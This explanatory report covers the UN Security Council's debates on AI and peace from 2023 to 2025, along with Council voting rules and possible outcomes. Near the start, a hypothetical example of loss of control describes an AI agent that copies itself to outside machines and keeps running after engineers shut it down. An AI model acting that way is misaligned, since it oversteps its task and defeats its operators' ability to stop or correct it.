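# The UN Security Council's debates on artificial intelligence and international peace and security

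## What is the Security Council, and what can a meeting there produce?

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states to which the UN Charter gives the main responsibility for international peace and security. Most of its work concerns wars, sanctions and peacekeeping missions, and it did not hold a formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) until 18 July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened one. Other members have since raised the subject several times, most recently in September, October and November 2026. Diplomats, scientists and company founders have used these meetings to argue over AI in war and the dangers of the technology itself. What a meeting can produce depends on the Council's membership and voting rules, the core of which dates from 1945.

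Speakers at these meetings mean several things by "AI". Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for anything from intelligence analysis to autonomous weapons. One example is a program that scans drone footage and proposes targets to an artillery officer. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary who chaired the 2023 meeting, was referring to military AI when he asked who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield, according to the United Nations summary of his speech. Misuse is when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as when a gang uses a chatbot to write malware that locks a hospital's computers.

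Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent assigned to tidy up a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines and keep running there after engineers shut down the original. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, currently the newest models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A text that regulated "frontier AI" would therefore cover different systems each year.

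### Fifteen members, nine votes and the veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year. Of the members elected for 2026, Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia serve until the end of that year, and Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia serve until the end of 2027 (UN Geneva, 2026). The French Foreign Ministry's *Newly elected members of the UN Security Council for the 2027-2028 term* (2026) lists the five members joining on 1 January 2027: Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe. Because a third of the seats change hands each January, support for a text on AI can change too.

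Under Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, each member has one vote and every decision needs at least nine votes in favour. Any nine are enough on procedural questions. On all other questions, the nine must include the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, so a single No from one of them defeats the draft. This is the veto, although the word does not appear in the Charter. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, because Council practice counts an abstention, or even an absence, as concurrence.

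By the end of March 2019, the Soviet Union and its successor Russia had cast 141 vetoes, the United States 85, the United Kingdom 32, France 18 and China 14. Britain and France had cast none since 1989. These figures come from *The UN Security Council Handbook*, a guide by Security Council Report, an independent research group that tracks the Council. They leave out what the handbook calls the "hidden" veto, where sponsors never table a draft because a permanent member has threatened to vote against it or clearly would. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a young subject like AI, because the absence of vetoes does not prove that nobody threatened one.

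The veto does not apply to procedural votes, including votes on whether the Council will discuss a subject. In December 2017 China called a vote to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea. The meeting went ahead, for the fourth year in a row, because the motion to hold it had enough votes and China's No counted like any other, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018). In the Council's early decades a permanent member could sometimes get round this with a "double veto", first vetoing the finding that a question was procedural and then vetoing the question itself. But members came to accept that adding an item to the agenda is procedural, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the companion website to Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws's manual of the same name.

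Votes of this kind are becoming more common. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws (2025) counted eight in 2024, the most for any year in their survey. A government that wants to keep AI out of the chamber has to persuade six other members to withhold their votes, whether or not it holds a permanent seat.

### How a presidency brings in a new subject

The presidency passes every month to the next member in English alphabetical order. In 2026 it went to France in September, Greece in October, Latvia in November and Liberia in December. The office brings no veto or extra vote, as The Rio Times' *Liberia Takes UN Security Council Chair* (2026) points out, but the president plans the month's programme and can add events of its own choosing, which diplomats call signature events. Liberia, whose flag flies on a large share of the world's merchant ships,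 chose a debate on seafarers caught in armed conflict. The Council took up AI in the same way, at signature events of the British presidency in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and of the South Korean presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The president cannot set the programme alone, because the members adopt it together, normally on the first working day of the month. On 1 December 2026 they failed to adopt one because they could not agree on a briefing by the chair of the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General* reports that the Council used a provisional calendar instead. Most disputes over the programme, like this one, concern a specific country. A general theme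 such as AI does not single out a country, so it is easier for a presidency to propose.

Every formal meeting also needs an agenda item. A presidency with an unusual theme can avoid a dispute over a new item by using "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is already on the Council's list and broad enough to cover almost any subject. Slovenia used it for a debate on leadership and respect for the Charter, announced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 6 September 2024 from the Representative of Slovenia* (2024). South Korea used it a year later for AI. Because the item is so broad, it doesn't commit the Council to anything on AI in particular, and the subject returns when a later presidency chooses to raise it.

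Before a meeting, the presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper that sets out the theme and the points it would like speakers to address. Britain attached its note to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), document S/2023/528, four days before the meeting. Members do not vote on a concept note and speakers can ignore it, but it frames the debate. According to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), one stated aim of the South Korean debate was to consider what role the Council itself might play on AI. A government that thinks the Council should have no such role then has to say so in public or avoid the point.

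### Four kinds of meeting

The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which diplomats call Note 507, sets out the Council's current working methods. At a *briefing*, invited speakers address the Council and then its members make statements. The July 2023 meeting was a briefing by the UN Secretary-General, a company founder and a Chinese professor. At an *open debate*, states outside the Council may also speak if they ask to. The second day of South Korea's open debate lasted just over three hours, and the speakers came from about forty such states.

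Both formats are public and leave a verbatim record, so they are good evidence of what governments are willing to say publicly. They are poorly suited to negotiation because Note 507 recommends a five-minute limit on statements and most speakers read out a text their ministry has already cleared.

An *Arria-formula meeting* is an informal meeting that any Council member can call without the consent of the rest. Members can stay away, and the UN keeps no written record. These rules make the format useful for subjects on which the Council is divided or unsure. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who in March 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest describe the violence in his country. No existing format allowed a private person to address them in private, so Arria invited the members to coffee in the delegates' lounge. Members used the format in February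 2013 to discuss climate change as a security issue, when they could not agree on a formal meeting (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Working Methods*). Albania and the United Arab Emirates used it in December 2023 for AI and disinformation (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

*Closed consultations* take place in a room beside the chamber. Only Council members and invited UN officials attend, and nobody keeps a formal record. Members negotiate texts there and in even less formal talks between delegations. One member, the "penholder", writes the draft and leads the negotiation. Any member may do this, though France, Britain and the United States have long been the penholders on most country files and have often settled a text among themselves before the elected members saw it. When the penholder thinks the draft is ready, it sets a deadline, usually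 24 hours away, and the text counts as agreed if no member objects by then. If a member objects, it "breaks silence" and negotiations resume.

### What can come out

Many Security Council meetings end without an agreed text. When the Council does agree on one, its weight depends on its form and even more on its wording.

| Outcome | What it takes | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | Speeches on the record, sometimes a summary by the presidency |
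| Press statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | A political message, not a decision of the Council |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members, at a formal meeting | A formal decision, generally not binding |
| Resolution | Nine votes in favour and no veto | A formal decision, which may do no more than recommend |
| Resolution with a binding decision | Nine votes in favour and no veto | A duty for every UN member state under Article 25 |

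A press statement carries the least weight of these texts, but later resolutions can still draw on it. In 2000 some members opposed a presidential statement on women in armed conflict, and the Council's president read out a statement to journalists instead. Later that year the Council cited that press statement in resolution 1325 and took up its recommendation for specialised training on the protection and needs of women and children, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012) describes. Later drafters could use a weak first text on AI in the same way. Note 507 also allows the Council to adopt the outcome of an open debate at a later date.

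Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The common belief that resolutions bind and other texts do not is too simple. The Procedure of the UN Security Council argues that legal force follows from the content of a decision and not from its format, and that members put most of their mandatory provisions into resolutions because people take resolutions more seriously. Many resolutions, for their part, contain nothing binding, and others mix the two. The working test is the verb. Where the Council "decides" something, states must comply; where it "calls upon" them, it recommends. The International Court of Justice, ruling in 1971 on South Africa's presence in Namibia, held that one must also look at the discussions behind a resolution and the Charter articles it invokes. (Sanctions and the use of force have their own gateway, in Chapter VII of the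 Charter.)

### An invented text on AI

Suppose Latvia drafts a resolution in which the Council decides that every state shall report to the Secretary-General, within three days, any incident in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. Twelve members vote in favour. If the other three are all elected members and vote No, the resolution still passes and binds every state, including those three. If one of the three is a permanent member and votes No, the resolution fails. If all three are permanent members and abstain, it passes. With only eight votes in favour and seven abstentions, it fails even though no member vetoed it.

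Latvia's diplomats will probably know before the vote if a permanent member intends to veto their draft. They can call the vote anyway, which forces that member to block the text in public. They can drop the draft, which keeps the threatened veto out of public view. Or they can replace "decides" with softer wording and offer the text as a presidential statement.

If the text becomes a presidential statement instead, all fifteen members must agree to it, so a single elected member such as Panama can block it, although Panama's vote alone could not have defeated the resolution. With fourteen members in favour and one elected member against, the Council can adopt a binding resolution but not a presidential statement, even though the statement is the weaker text. A member with doubts can let the statement through and dissociate itself from it afterwards, as Lebanon did in 2011 and Venezuela did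 in 2015 over two paragraphs. The Procedure of the UN Security Council finds no case in which this made a statement invalid.

If Panama holds out, the Council can't issue a press statement instead, because that also needs the agreement of all fifteen members. The remaining option is a summary that the presidency writes and circulates in its own name, which doesn't need the members' agreement or commit them to anything. Liberia plans to issue one for its debate on seafarers, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Sets Security Council Agenda*.

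## What happened at the first debate, in July 2023?

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m. Three invited speakers and all fifteen members spoke. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of their speeches (S/PV.9381). Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, took over the chair from James Cleverly before the end.

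The Council had previously discussed AI only as part of wider subjects. These included cybersecurity and the use of technology in peacekeeping in 2021, and technology and security in 2022. China, with Kenya and Mexico, had also organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021, as Security Council Report noted just before the British meeting.

### Why Britain called the meeting

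Rishi Sunak's government was trying to make Britain a centre of AI diplomacy that year. It published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and on 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety in the autumn. Britain's turn as Council president came in July.

British officials described the purpose of the Council meeting slightly differently. James Kariuki, Woodward's deputy, spoke of "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" in an interview for *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), published by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. Woodward was more specific at her press conference on 3 July. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, she said that no country could manage the technology alone and that it was not hard to imagine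 what would happen if nobody regulated autonomous weapons or if AI controlled nuclear weapons.

Britain was also open about its commercial interest in AI. The UK government's press release on the day of the meeting, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, put the AI sector's contribution to the British economy at £3.7 billion and its workforce at more than 50,000. In a release the day before, *Foreign Secretary to focus on AI and Russia during UN presidency*, the government said the country "stands to gain" from the sector's growth.

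Britain expected the summit, not the Council, to produce agreements. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, said the summit would "agree targeted, rapid, internationally coordinated action", while the Council session was announced as a discussion of AI's implications. This expectation was probably realistic, because the host of a summit chooses the guests and drafts the communiqué, but in the Council Britain had to deal with Russia. Cleverly was also in New York that week to lead a session on the war in Ukraine. He used part of his speech on AI to promote the summit.

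The list of speakers changed at short notice. On 2 July, Security Council Report expected the speakers to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Woodward's letter announcing the meeting, signed on 14 July, instead named Jack Clark, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both line-ups paired someone from a Western AI company with someone from China.

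### What the concept note asked

Britain's paper for the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023), mostly lists possible uses and dangers of AI. The uses include monitoring ceasefires in real time, making mine clearance more accurate and checking compliance with sanctions. They also include a UN experiment that would let mediators consult large numbers of people at once in their own dialects. The dangers include deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. That list does not mention autonomous weapons, although Woodward had raised them with reporters less than two weeks before the note went out.

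The note ends with three questions from Britain to Council members. The first was how they could promote safe and responsible development of AI without losing its benefits for poorer countries. The second was how AI could improve the UN's own peace work, and what protection peacekeepers might need from its effects. The third was how the Council could "better monitor and prevent" the risk that AI would make conflicts worse.

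Only the last of these involved a new task for the Council, and Britain's own suggestions were cautious. It suggested that members could promote the use of AI to prevent conflict, give outside experts a platform and affirm the importance of international cooperation. Its most concrete idea was that they could consider AI when writing mandates and resolutions on other subjects, for example by adding a paragraph on AI-made disinformation to a peacekeeping mandate. Britain did not propose a resolution on AI itself.

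### What the three briefers asked for

António Guterres, the Secretary-General, made the most requests and addressed most of them to UN member states in general. He welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and named three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews scientific research. Guterres did not choose between them, but he wanted the new body to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, which is much more than reviewing research. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of 2023.

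He acknowledged the difficulties. Powerful models were already available to the public, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders almost without trace. Private companies also had a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Each of these makes the IAEA harder to copy, because its inspectors deal mainly with governments and measurable material.

Guterres also said that his forthcoming policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, would call on states to finish negotiating a binding ban on certain lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. The ban would cover systems that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", the body of rules on conduct in war. A government could read the "and" as setting two conditions, so that a weapon with no human control would escape the ban if its owner could show that it could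 be used within those rules. Earlier in the speech, Guterres had agreed with experts who wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons without human control, and he had not added the second condition.

The brief would also recommend national AI strategies, talks on norms for military AI and a global framework for the use of AI in counter-terrorism. Guterres urged states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons. He asked the Council itself only to "exercise leadership" and point the way towards common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight.

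Clark, who appeared by video, argued that the world could not leave AI to companies. He said private firms would keep deciding how the technology developed because they had the computers, data and money to build the most capable systems. Their products could be misused or behave in ways their makers had not foreseen, because developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Governments needed to hold these firms to account, he argued, but there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, so the companies knew more about their products than any regulator did.

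He concluded that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test a system for a given capability or flaw, and that governments should invest in this. He described AI as a kind of labour that anyone with enough money can buy, and argued that societies could test AI systems just as they test people before letting them work in an ambulance or an army. Without such tests, he warned, regulation might lead to regulatory capture, where the regulated firms shape the rules.

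Clark was an interested party, since Anthropic builds Claude, one of the products he named, and would have to undergo any tests that governments adopted. He did not flatter his industry, but he proposed no particular test and no role for the Council. He and Guterres also differed on what should come first. Clark said that an approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked good measurement would fail. Guterres had just proposed a new international body and hoped it would gather the missing expertise.

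Zeng, who said he was giving his personal view, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, to deal with near-term and long-term challenges. This was the only request that the Council could have granted by itself. He argued that experts would find it easier than diplomats to agree on scientific and technical points, and could then advise the members. He also said that humans should keep "adequate, effective and responsible" control of every AI-enabled weapon and make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons, and that governments should not hand diplomatic negotiations to AI. He wanted the UN to have the central role in building a global framework.

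None of the fifteen members discussed the working group in their speeches. China's ambassador thanked Zeng for his briefing but did not mention the group. Several members praised Guterres's efforts or called for international rules, but no member endorsed the new UN body he proposed, and Russia opposed any supranational oversight of AI.

### Did AI belong before the Council?

The elected members at the time were Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil made the fullest case for caution. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out a smooth opening paragraph on AI and global security, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He used the demonstration to argue for humility, saying that even the best researchers could not yet judge the full scale of the changes ahead.

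Brazil's França Danese mainly argued that it was "premature" to see AI chiefly as a security matter, because companies had developed it mostly for civilian purposes and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He warned that if the debate concentrated in the Council, governments would "overly securitize" a subject that touches every part of life, and most countries would have no seat in the discussion. He preferred the General Assembly and pointed to its working group on digital security, which was already making progress. He still wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents involving AI.

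Ghana was hesitant for a related reason. It wanted principles and frameworks for AI, but thought that writing them should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake and limits on AI would be hard to enforce without global consensus. Ghana did not object to the Council using AI, and it made one of the boldest claims of the day for the technology's benefits. It said AI tools that gauged Libyan public opinion had helped Libya rise in the 2022 Global Peace Index. The ambassador offered no evidence that separated the software's effect from the many other things that influence a country's rank.

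Five elected members saw a role for the Council:

- **Malta** went furthest. It said the Council "must push for strong AI governance" and had an "anticipatory role", which meant following developments closely and dealing with threats in good time.
- **Switzerland** spoke of a responsibility to monitor AI proactively. It also wanted the Council to encourage peace missions to use the technology, and a Swiss university was already building an analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre.
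- **Albania** saw work for the Council in promoting standards for how states use AI and in assessing the risks.
- **Ecuador** called the use of robots in war an "existential challenge that the Council cannot neglect". It also argued that AI fell under resolution 2518 of 2020, in which the Council had backed new technologies for the safety of peacekeepers.
- **Japan** concentrated on practical uses, including AI to make the Council's own decision-making more efficient and transparent.

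The two camps were closer than this list suggests. Switzerland said the Council should follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework, which would have answered much of Ghana's objection. Japan's proposals did not require the Council to regulate anyone. The camps disagreed mainly about timing, especially Brazil and Malta. Brazil wanted the Council to respond only after an incident, as it does with most crises, while Malta wanted it to act on the risk beforehand.

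Gabon, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates did not take a clear side. They wanted international rules, but addressed their proposals to the UN or its member states and gave the Council no particular task. Mozambique said it would support a treaty if there were credible evidence that AI threatens human existence. The Emirates wanted agreed rules "before it is too late", but warned that overregulation would hurt emerging economies. Among the permanent members, Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, while China and the United States each saw some use in discussing it there.

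### What came of it

The Council adopted no text, as Security Council Report had expected. It wrote two weeks before the meeting that "no outcome is anticipated".

The press was most interested in a company founder's warning that big tech companies could not be trusted. ClickOrlando, an American outlet, ran the Associated Press report as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023). Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, was enthusiastic about the meeting, and three days later his *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023) said that "essentially all countries" had called for an international system. This is too generous, because the members who wanted international rules wanted very different things and Russia had ruled out a supranational overseer. *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*, a report on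 The OWP, a peace-advocacy site, described the permanent members' reaction to Guterres's proposed agency as "muted", and their speeches support that description.

The sharpest criticism of Britain came from the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), a charity that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. Woodward had told one of its staff that the "two big areas of concern" would be autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. But UNA-UK's *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) pointed out that Cleverly had touched only briefly on accountability for decisions in battle and had not mentioned autonomous weapons. The verbatim record confirms this. Cleverly did mention the "quest for weapons of mass destruction", but not AI control of nuclear weapons, the danger Woodward had described to reporters. UNA-UK still hoped the meeting showed that Britain was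 becoming more open on the subject, and wanted it to take the issue to the General Assembly because arms-control talks in Geneva were deadlocked.

Other bodies have since met some of the requests made at the debate. Guterres's advisory board issued reports in 2023 and 2024, and states included some of its recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. The compact provided for a global dialogue on AI policy and an international scientific panel. The panel first met in July 2026, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). Of Guterres's three models, theளpanel and dialogue are closest to the climate body and very different from the IAEA.

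His deadline for the weapons ban proved harder to meet. In September 2025 he repeated the request to the Council, with the same deadline, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, though by then the idea of a treaty had gained support in the General Assembly.

National governments took up part of Clark's request outside the UN. The British summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and produced a declaration that many AI risks are international and need international cooperation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the United States later set up an AI Safety Institute, which announced plans to lead an international network on the science of AI safety. This gave governments some of the testing capacity Clark had said they lacked, but the plan for a network did not by itself supply the common standards he had said were missing.

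The Council does not seem to have created the working group Zeng suggested. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an inventory of UN activity on AI, which lists three entries for the Council up to the end of 2024, all of them meetings without a vote.

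## How did the Council return to AI between late 2023 and 2025?

After the British meeting, Council members discussed AI at two Arria-formula meetings, in December 2023 and April 2025, and at two formal ones. The United States led the first formal meeting in December 2024, and South Korea held the second, an open debate that ran over three sittings, in September 2025.

### Two informal meetings and an American one

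Albania and the United Arab Emirates were the first to bring the Council back to AI, in the last month of their terms. Their Arria-formula meeting dealt with AI's effect on disinformation and hate speech, a much narrower subject than the British agenda. The subject suited an informal meeting because members could discuss false videos and incitement without first settling whether AI belonged on the Council's agenda, which Brazil had doubted in July. But the meeting produced no official record for later drafters to cite.

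Disinformation came up again at the South Korean debate. Romania's foreign minister said that foreign interference in her country's democratic processes had included AI-generated content and AI-supported social media campaigns, according to the United Nations transcript. Bangladesh's envoy argued that false stories spread fast in such a densely populated country and soon have consequences offline.

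The Council held its second formal meeting on AI, the 9821st meeting in its history, on 19 December 2024. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired it a month before the Biden administration left office. By then, governments had agreed several texts on AI outside the Council. The United States had launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, whose endorsers include Canada, Israel and Bulgaria, and the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024. In October 2024, the Council had agreed a presidential statement on following scientific developments more systematically.

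Guterres spoke again and warned that humanity's fate must never be left to the "black box" of an algorithm, a line that Ecuador's foreign minister repeated to the Council the following year. The outside experts were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Li argued for more public investment in AI research and more cooperation between countries. LeCun argued for open models like those Meta was giving away, which anyone can download and adapt, and wanted people all over the world to help build them.

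At the first meeting, in 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic had mainly wanted governments to be able to test what companies built. Li and LeCun were more concerned with who gets to build AI at all, and many governments made the same complaint in 2025.

Greece, France and South Korea held the second Arria-formula meeting, on trustworthy AI, in April 2025. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, said in September that South Korea's open debate built on that meeting. All three conveners later held the Council presidency in months when it discussed AI: South Korea in September 2025, France in September 2026 and Greece in October 2026. Arria-formula meetings are informal and can't adopt anything, but they let a few interested governments try out a subject before one of them holds the presidency.

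### South Korea's open debate

The 10005th meeting opened at 3 p.m. on 24 September 2025, with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, presiding. It fell in the week when leaders come to New York for the General Assembly, and so many asked to speak that the first sitting ran for three hours and most states outside the Council had to wait. The meeting resumed twice, first on the following afternoon. At the last sitting, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister called it "one of the most popular debates".

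South Korea had circulated its concept note (S/2025/593) six days earlier. The note had three aims: to encourage reflection on how countries could gain the benefits of AI and limit its risks; to let states describe their own approaches to AI, including in their armed forces; and to consider what the Council itself might do. South Korea asked about the Council's role more directly than Britain had in 2023, but left the answer open.

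Like Britain in 2023, South Korea had its own diplomatic project to promote. With the Netherlands, it had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The two countries had also proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, adopted in December 2024. On the day of the debate, a commission that the Dutch government had set up under REAIM presented its final report after 18 months of work. Many speakers in the debate praised the REAIM process.

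In his own speech, Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to be a predator or a companion, and said it was neither possible nor realistic to reverse technological progress. He wanted the Council to reassess the security landscape and "seek new collective responses", as it had done with terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, but he did not say what those responses should be.

### What the three briefers wanted

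Guterres proposed a new UN body to the Council in 2023. When he addressed the Council in 2025, he had part of what he wanted, because the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI the month before. He now mostly asked for help making these work. According to the UN transcript, he asked governments to nominate experts for the panel and fund it, and to support voluntary funding for AI skills and computing in poorer countries.

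He also wanted states to begin a separate process on military AI, open to all of them, as he had recommended in a report to the General Assembly. On the use of force, he told the Council and all other member states that they must ensure military AI complies with international law and remains under human control. As in 2023, he did not ask the Council to do anything that only it could do.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts assess the evidence on advanced AI. He described the dangers of misuse, loss of control and concentrated power, and said governments should plan for the worst outcomes even if they were unlikely. His main requests were that governments spend much more on research into safe AI and that they be able to see and control what companies are doing, so that firms don't make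 the most important decisions in secret.

Bengio also told the Council about a public appeal for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, which he had signed along with more than 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. He added that countries that do not trust each other would need technical ways to verify that an agreement was being kept, as they did with nuclear weapons, and that for AI these would involve both software and hardware. Few of the diplomats discussed verification, but any Council text that limited what AI developers may build would face the same difficulty.

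Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke about access to AI. The leading companies had made progress by using ever more data and computing power, which left the most advanced models in the hands of a few firms in a few countries. She said this was unfair and also bad for science, because researchers elsewhere could not try other approaches. She proposed smaller systems that learn from much less data, as children do, and work properly in languages other than English.

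Choi asked for public money for risky research, shared datasets and computing, and fellowships to connect researchers across borders. The Council has no budget for any of this, but her speech was useful to governments that wanted to argue later in the debate that unequal access was a security problem.

### What should the Council itself do?

Many speakers answered South Korea's third question in general terms, saying that the Council had an important role or should stay informed. Karol Nawrocki, the president of Poland, went further and said the Council could take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and could enforce standards limiting its use against humans, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Mitsotakis said that the Council had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons and must now "rise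 to govern the age of AI".

The nuclear comparison is a better argument for the Council enforcing rules than for it writing them. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, outside the Council. The Council's best-known nuclear work came later, when it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. Costa Rica wanted the treaty's members to examine the risks of AI in nuclear forces at their next review conference.

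Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that weapons of mass destruction are hard to acquire, move and develop, whereas AI has no physical borders and is very hard to keep from hostile actors. He still wanted coordinated action, and he quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky, who had said that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

A few states named particular measures:

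- **Guatemala** said the Council could consider red lines for three things: AI that improves its own design, AI that copies itself without human help, and AI that assists in making weapons of mass destruction.
- **Lithuania** wanted targeted sanctions against those who misuse AI to threaten international peace and security.
- **Morocco** suggested following resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar text would cover AI capabilities that such groups might acquire.
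- **Slovenia** asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security.
- **Burundi** wanted a group of international experts on AI risks to peace and security. It also wanted the Council to write AI into the mandates of peace operations where appropriate.

Slovenia's request would have been the easiest to grant, because it needed no new body and put no duty on any state. Burundi's request resembled Yi Zeng's 2023 proposal for a working group. Guatemala, Lithuania and Morocco asked for much more. Imposing sanctions, or duties on every state, would need a binding resolution that no permanent member vetoed, and the United States said in the same debate that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

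Singapore took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, saw three roles for the Council: to use AI in its own work, to give states a place to exchange experience and build confidence, and to take a broader view of what threatens peace. He said an AI incident could lead two governments to misread each other and escalate, and that the Council might then have to coordinate the response. Brazil had said in 2023 that the Council should be ready for incidents involving AI, so cautious governments might also accept this idea.

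Other speakers were more interested in AI as a tool for the Council. Austria wanted the Council to explore using AI for early warning and to support mediation. The Philippines suggested using it to monitor sanctions and assess threats. Canada thought the Council was well placed to affirm that international law applies to AI, and that doing so could guide discussions elsewhere in the UN. Such a statement would be more modest than new rules, although members would still have to agree on the wording.

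Brazil had left the Council by then but still held its earlier view. Its representative said in the last sitting that the General Assembly "remains the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area", according to the United Nations transcript. India similarly wanted states to discuss arms control in inclusive forums such as the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission. Mexico thought the Council could usefully host legal and technical discussions and support legal reviews before armed forces add AI to a weapon, as long as it did not duplicate work done elsewhere.

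In 2023, Malta was the member most in favor of a Council role on AI. By 2025 it was no longer on the Council, and it addressed its appeals to the UN and the international community without proposing any task specifically for the Council. Governments probably see more for the Council to do when they have a seat on it.

Some delegations used the debate to raise particular conflicts. Pakistan's defence minister cited the use of autonomous munitions in his country's recent fighting with India. India replied the next day with an accusation of cross-border terrorism, and Pakistan responded at the end of the debate. Malaysia spent most of its speech accusing Israel of using AI to kill civilians in Gaza and demanded action against it. Israel regretted that some delegations had "politicized" the subject, and it called for caution in restricting military AI. A Council decision on who has misused AI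 would face the same disputes as the wars themselves.

### "Digital colonialism" and unequal access

The Council's African members made the sharpest case on access to AI. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism, particularly in Africa", by which he meant that outsiders too often control the technology and the data while the communities most affected have little say. He wanted partnerships with the African Union and support for African plans to give countries control of their own data and help them develop their own systems.

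Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said internet coverage was 38 per cent in Africa, against a world average of more than 68 per cent. He added that the continent had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of global capacity to store and process data, and that Africa refused to become "a lab rat" for new technologies. Musa Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone argued that Africans had suffered from earlier inventions too, including gunpowder. He wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies have over everyone else.

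Kenya's minister for the digital economy, William Kabogo Gitau, did the most to connect the injustice described in these speeches to the Council's mandate of peace and security. He said that developing countries supply raw data and talent to foreign companies, earn little in return and then depend on those companies' products. He argued that a country without its own experts is exposed to espionage and manipulation from abroad. Closing the gap was therefore a matter of "shared security", not charity, he said, and developing countries should help write the rules for AI instead of merely following them.

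The Democratic Republic of the Congo's minister said that one aim of the war under way in her country was to seize minerals used in AI hardware. She proposed a digital system for tracing such minerals from the mine onwards. Of all the arguments on access, this was the closest to the Council's usual business, because it concerned the financing of an armed conflict rather than the distribution of a technology.

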